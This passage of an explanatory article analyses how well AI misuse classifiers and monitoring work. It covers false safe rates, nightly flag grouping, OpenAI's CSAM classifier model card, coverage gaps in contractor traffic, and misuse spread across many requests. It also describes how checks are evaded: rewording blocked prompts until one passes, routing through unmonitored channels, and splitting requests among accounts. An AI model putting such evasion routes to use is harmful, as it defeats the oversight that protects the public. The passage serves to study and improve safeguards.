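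To check the stronger classifier, people would have to label a sample of conversations that both models passed. A grader from another developer could also help, because it may miss different things. Outsiders can do little of this alone. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* recommends studying monitoring systems much more thoroughly, but its researchers had no access to the frontier companies' systems.

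### What reviewers would see

Suppose a service has a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and self-assessment performs as it did in the test. It would catch 780 harmful conversations, miss 220 and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers who read all 10,770 flagged conversations would know the precision exactly but wouldn't see any of the 220 misses.

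Anthropic reduces this workload by grouping the flags by organisation every night, 凤凰网 reports. Accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team. Suppose the threshold were three flags in a day and errors were independent. An innocent user with 20 conversations that day would have about a 0.1% chance of reaching it, while someone with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach it, so the FSR for persistent offenders would be far below 22%. But someone who had only three conversations, all harmful, would reach the threshold just 47% of the time, and someone who had only one harmful conversation could not reach it at all.

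Errors aren't independent in practice. A security tester's legitimate work may trigger the same false alarm all day, so Anthropic can add a note to the instruction to exempt approved testing. A large company would also collect many false alarms just by having many conversations. With 10,000 conversations a day, a FUR of 1% gives about 100 false alarms, so the operator would need to look at the share of conversations flagged as well as the number.

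Self-assessment works less well as a live filter. When Anthropic used it to block attacks, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Blocking shows attackers which messages trigger the filter, so they can reword those messages until one gets through. A check that runs afterwards doesn't give them this feedback, but it can't undo help that Claude has already given.

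### What OpenAI published about an image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material, with a model card (a document describing how a model works and performs) that reports results from offline and online evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). The two kinds of evaluation give an operator different rates. The classifier judges images, not queries, so its error rates don't apply to text classifiers.

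An offline evaluation runs the classifier on images that already have labels. OpenAI had access to past case data through NCMEC, so it could count the abusive images that the classifier missed. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The FSR was therefore 38.7% for images tagged as Black and 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups.

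ROOST adds that the classifier did worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hadn't tested it on video. Even the offline FSR may underestimate the rate on real uploads. Past cases contain images that someone has already found, so the test may include few examples of abuse that people and existing tools tend to overlook.

In an online evaluation on images uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would nearly double precision, but it doesn't show either tool's false safe rate, because nobody knows the total number of abusive images in real traffic.

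Suppose the old tool flags 1,000 images and the new one flags 520, and each finds 300 abusive images. Precision rises from 30% to 58%. Both tools have an FSR of 9% if the uploads contain 330 abusive images and 50% if they contain 600, but OpenAI's comparison would look the same in either case.

Early users of the classifier also reported results:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
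| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision, for high-confidence flags only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children | Recall for one kind of material, so an FSR of 10% |

Of the three results, only SafetyKit's gives an FSR, and that rate depends on how the company found the cases. If it used another classifier to find them, the cases would not include images that both classifiers overlook.

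The model card also explains why precision can differ greatly between a test set and live traffic, as ROOST notes. Much of the difference comes from prevalence, because precision falls when abusive images are rarer.

Rodriguez and colleagues write that other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools have smaller gaps between groups. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that buyers typically can't tell how a tool works. Some developers train on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined method can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, so two tools with the same precision could miss very different images.

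### Queries that never reach the classifier

A classifier can't catch a query that it never receives. If coverage is the share of unsafe queries that the classifier checks, and an unchecked query counts as a miss, then

effective FSR = 1 − coverage × (1 − FSR).

With 90% coverage and an FSR of 10%, the classifier catches 81% of all unsafe queries (90% of 90%), so the effective FSR is 19%. Halving the classifier's own FSR to 5% would reduce the effective FSR to 14.5%, while extending coverage to all unsafe queries would reduce it to 10%. Even a perfect classifier would have an effective FSR of 10% at 90% coverage.

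According to Constantin's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover the roughly 133 million contractor exchanges mentioned earlier, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no flags from this traffic reached reviewers.

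The effective FSR on these exchanges was 100%, no matter how well the classifiers performed in tests. An operator can look for such gaps by sending known unsafe queries through every route to the model, including contractor and internal accounts, and checking that each one triggers a flag.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sixty-two is a small number for 133 million exchanges, but it excludes any harmful request that Sonnet also missed.

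The share of traffic that a classifier checks can be a poor estimate of its coverage of unsafe queries, because people who intend harm may seek out unchecked routes. If 90% of queries go through the classifier but half of the unsafe ones bypass it, an FSR of 10% becomes an effective FSR of 55%. The contractor platforms could have offered such a route. Constantin reports Anthropic's assessment that, before April 2026, someone planning harm could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

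### Misuse spread over many requests

A classifier that judges one query at a time can also miss harm that no single query reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps for defrauding users and surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such operations are. Building a dating app takes many ordinary requests, such as one for a chat screen, and a classifier could correctly label each one safe. Its FSR on single queries could then be zero even though it missed the operation as a whole.

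Looking at a user's requests together can reveal misuse that no single request shows. Suppose one user in 10,000 is building a scam, and scammers make each of that user's requests twice as often as other users do. After one such request, the chance that the user is a scammer is only 0.02%. If the requests are independent evidence, the chance rises to about 9% after ten and 77% after fifteen. An operator with a λ of 10 should flag the user after about ten requests, although no single request comes close to the threshold. Requests for the same project usually resemble each other, so in practice the evidence would build up more slowly.

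Self-assessment can use some of this evidence because Claude judges the conversation so far instead of one message, and the nightly grouping connects conversations from the same organisation. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026 this helped Anthropic shut down a group that was using Claude Code to write scripts for large-scale romance and investment scams.

Grouping requests is harder when the operator doesn't keep them. Some of Anthropic's business customers have zero-retention arrangements that prevent the company from storing their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that helps these customers find misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in their own cloud. Neither this tool nor the nightly grouping would easily connect requests that people working together had split among unrelated accounts or different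 companies' models.
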